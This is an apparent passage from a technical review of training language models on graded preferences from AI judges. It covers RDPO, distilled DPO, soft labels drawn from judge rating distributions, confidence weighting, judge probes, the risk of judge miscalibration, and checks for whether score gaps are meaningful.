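Further tests used SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At every size, RDPO's responses beat the starting model's more than 90% of the time. The best β₁ for the 1.7B model was 0.005, which gives the same ratings far more weight than was best for the 7B models. The theory does not predict that the best weight depends on model size.

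Fisch and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on ordinary data. On Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, distilled DPO beat the starting model 65.6% of the time and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time. Compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time, and the rest were ties. The researchers trained the reward model on the same pairs as the policy, so its scores added no information beyond the labels. The experiment therefore tests the benefit of finite targets more than that of recovering a discarded score.

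### Judges that return only a verdict

Some developers ask an AI judge for a verdict or a whole-number rating and record only the answer it writes. The judge is a language model that assigns a probability to each option before writing its answer, so developers with access to those probabilities can recover a graded preference from a single call.

Suppose a judge gives one response an 8 with probability 60% and a 9 with probability 40%, and gives another an 8 with probability 60% and a 7 with probability 40%. The most likely rating is 8 for both, so recording only that rating produces a tie. The mean ratings are 8.4 and 7.6. If the two ratings are independent, the first response gets the higher one 64% of the time and ties 36% of the time, so its win rate is 82% when each tie counts as half a win.

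Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using the mean of a judge's distribution with using its most likely answer, across four judge models and two sets of pairs with human labels. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judge rated each response separately on a nine-point scale, without first writing an explanation, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

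Much of the gain came from ties, where the judge's most likely rating was the same for both responses. These were 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. In those pairs, the right response had the higher mean rating 72% and 69% of the time, so many ties hid a difference the judge could detect. A 99-point scale did not remove the ties, which still made up 20% of pairs with GPT-4o and 24% with Llama.

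Wang and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation first narrows the distribution. For GPT-4o's separate ratings on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. When judges gave scores, leaving out the explanation usually improved accuracy, whether the researchers used the most likely rating or the mean. But smaller judges that had to name a winner directly often did much worse without an explanation.

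A developer can use a win rate p recovered in this way as a soft label, training on the pair in both orders with weights p and 1 − p. The learned gap is then the log-odds of p, the same as with many repeated verdicts, but it requires only one call to the judge. *Ministral 3* uses calibrated probabilities from its reward model for the same purpose. Wang and colleagues tested only how well the judges agree with people, and did not train a policy on the graded preferences.

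*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* does train policies, but uses confidence as a weight. A small model with a scalar output learns from human labels on 30% of the data and then labels the rest. Each of its labels enters the DPO loss with weight

2σ(g) − 1

which is 0.46 for A over B and 0.995 for A over C. At the start of training, this has exactly the same effect as a soft label with p = σ(g), up to the choice of response order, because both losses have a slope of σ(g) − 1/2 in size. Later they diverge. A soft label stops pushing at m = g, while a weighted hard label only pushes more slowly. The weight therefore reduces the influence of doubtful pairs without restoring the size of the gap.

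The next table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's response above its starting model's, averaged over three datasets.

| Model trained | Human labels | Weak labels, no weights | Weak labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |

The gains were larger for smaller models. Each figure comes from a single run, and the starting models differed because the researchers first fine-tuned each one on the responses its own labels marked as chosen. The unweighted method also trained its small annotator differently, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

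In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for the lost preference in the judge's internal activations by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict human labels from them. On LLMBar, where the more polished answer is deliberately the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time, even when averaged over both response orders. The probe reached 84.6%. Part of the probe's accuracy came from learning that shorter answers win on LLMBar, but it still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed length and eight other surface features from the activations, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

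They then trained small policies with DPO on labels from three sources and tested them on held-out human-labelled pairs. With LLMBar data and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, accuracy was 46.3% with the judge's verdicts, 78.7% with the probe's labels and 82.5% with human labels. On RewardBench 2, the probe's labels beat the verdicts by only one to three points. The probe needs human labels, and these results show that it recovers which answer is better but don't show that it recovers how much better.

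### The miscalibration objection

Every method in this section assumes that the gaps between the judge's scores are meaningful, not just their order. A judge may rank responses well and still space them arbitrarily, since nothing in a ten-point rubric makes the step from 3 to 4 worth as much as the step from 8 to 9. In that case, keeping the gaps teaches the policy the judge's miscalibration, and discarding them removes that error. A policy trained on the size of the scores can also gain more from a response the judge has badly overrated.

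The running example, with true scores of 9, 8 and 3, β = 2 and a uniform reference policy, shows when this matters. The last column gives the loss in penalised reward compared with the best policy. The third row shows DPO trained on all three certain labels and stopped at the best possible moment. This training spaces the responses evenly.

| Training signal | A | B | C | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
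| Correct scores: 9, 8, 3 | 60% | 37% | 3% | 0 |
| Distorted scores: 9, 7, 3 | 71% | 26% | 4% | 0.05 |
| Order only, evenly spaced | 69% | 23% | 8% | 0.12 |
| Distorted scores: 9, 6, 5 | 74% | 16% | 10% | 0.27 |

All four signals have the right order. Moderately wrong gaps do better than no gaps, but the last judge puts the large gap in the wrong place and does worse than even spacing. In practice, DPO training would rarely stop at the best moment, so this comparison favours the labels.

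Depending on its size, a judge's bias can make either hard labels or scores look better. Suppose A should lead B by one point. If the judge adds half a point to B for its length, A still wins and the hard label doesn't change, but distilled DPO trains on half the correct gap. If the judge adds a point and a half, the label reverses. DPO then treats B as the certain winner, while distilled DPO gives it a lead of only half a point.

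The robustness tests by Viano and colleagues address only part of the objection. One test swapped the scores of the two responses in 10% or 30% of the pairs. With β₁ = 1/40, RDPO on Llama-3.1-8B got worse quickly as the number of swaps rose, but with β₁ = 1/10 it was almost unaffected. Adding normal noise to the ratings gave a similar result. But the swaps left the labels correct, whereas in a synthetic pipeline the same mistake would usually reverse the label too. Zero-mean noise also differs from the errors of a judge that consistently stretches one part of its scale or favours long answers.

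Fisch and colleagues come closer to testing a consistent bias. They relabelled pairs of Reddit summaries with one reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward, and selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They then trained the reward models for distillation on these skewed sets. When the longer summary won half the time or less, distilled DPO reached a higher true reward than DPO and IPO, so the learned scores were still more useful than the skewed labels they came from.

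Fisch and colleagues did better still in that range with an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset of the data with a different length bias. For each example, they trained the policy to fit the scores of whichever reward model it already matched best, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. When the training data favoured short summaries, the best match was often a reward model with the opposite bias. Choosing the subsets required knowing that length was the problem. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain.

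Other results support the objection. On LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram used the judge's margin, the strength of its preference for one verdict over the other, to predict which verdicts were wrong. The margin scored 0.431, where chance is 0.5, so a large margin was a slight sign of error. Weighting pairs by margin would have given the mistakes more influence. LLMBar is an adversarial test, and the margin should be more reliable on ordinary data. On MT-Bench, another set of human comparisons, Wang and colleagues measured the squared error between the judge's graded preference and the share of people who agreed. Using the mean rating reduced this error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o, so the size of the preference was informative there.

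The formula that converts a gap into a weight can matter as much as whether the developer uses a weight. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* tried four formulas with the same small annotator. The one given above averaged 72.7% over three datasets, compared with 68.4% for the raw gap capped at 1. Neither formula gives a smaller gap more weight than a larger one, so the difference comes from how much weight each gap receives.

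Rho's method, MADPO, uses the gap in the opposite way. It strengthens the signal from pairs with small gaps, on the grounds that subtle preferences are the most informative, and weakens it for pairs with large gaps. On Reddit summaries, it had a net win-rate advantage of about 5% over the strongest baseline at standard sampling temperatures. Confidence weighting, which treats a small gap as a sign of doubt, also beat its baselines, so an improvement from gap-dependent training is weak evidence that the gaps are correct.

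### Checks before trusting the gaps

The most useful check requires a few hundred pairs, each labeled by several people. The developer groups the pairs by the judge's score gap and calculates how often people prefer the higher-scoring response in each group. If one point of score is one unit of log-odds, the win rates should be about 73% at a gap of 1 and 88% at a gap of 2. If the win rates rise steadily but follow a different curve, the developer can replace each gap with the log-odds that people's choices imply. If the win rates are flat beyond some gap, larger gaps don't further predict how often people agree with the judge, and capping them loses little.

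One curve for the whole dataset can hide a bias, so it helps to draw separate curves for easy and hard prompts, and for pairs where the longer response won and pairs where it lost. If the curves differ, the same gap means different things in different groups, and no single value of β or β₁ can correct that. The developer can also check whether the judge's errors are concentrated among small gaps. If errors are as common among large gaps, as on LLMBar, weighting by confidence will not help.

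Agreement with win rates doesn't show how much an improvement matters. To weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another, a developer needs ratings of importance, such as the willingness-to-pay data that Whitfill and Slocum collected.

For the last check, the developer shuffles the gaps among the pairs, leaves the labels in place, and runs the training. The average margin and the range of margins stay the same, but the gaps no longer match the responses. If RDPO does as well with shuffled gaps as with real ones, its advantage over DPO comes from having a margin and not from the judge's scores.
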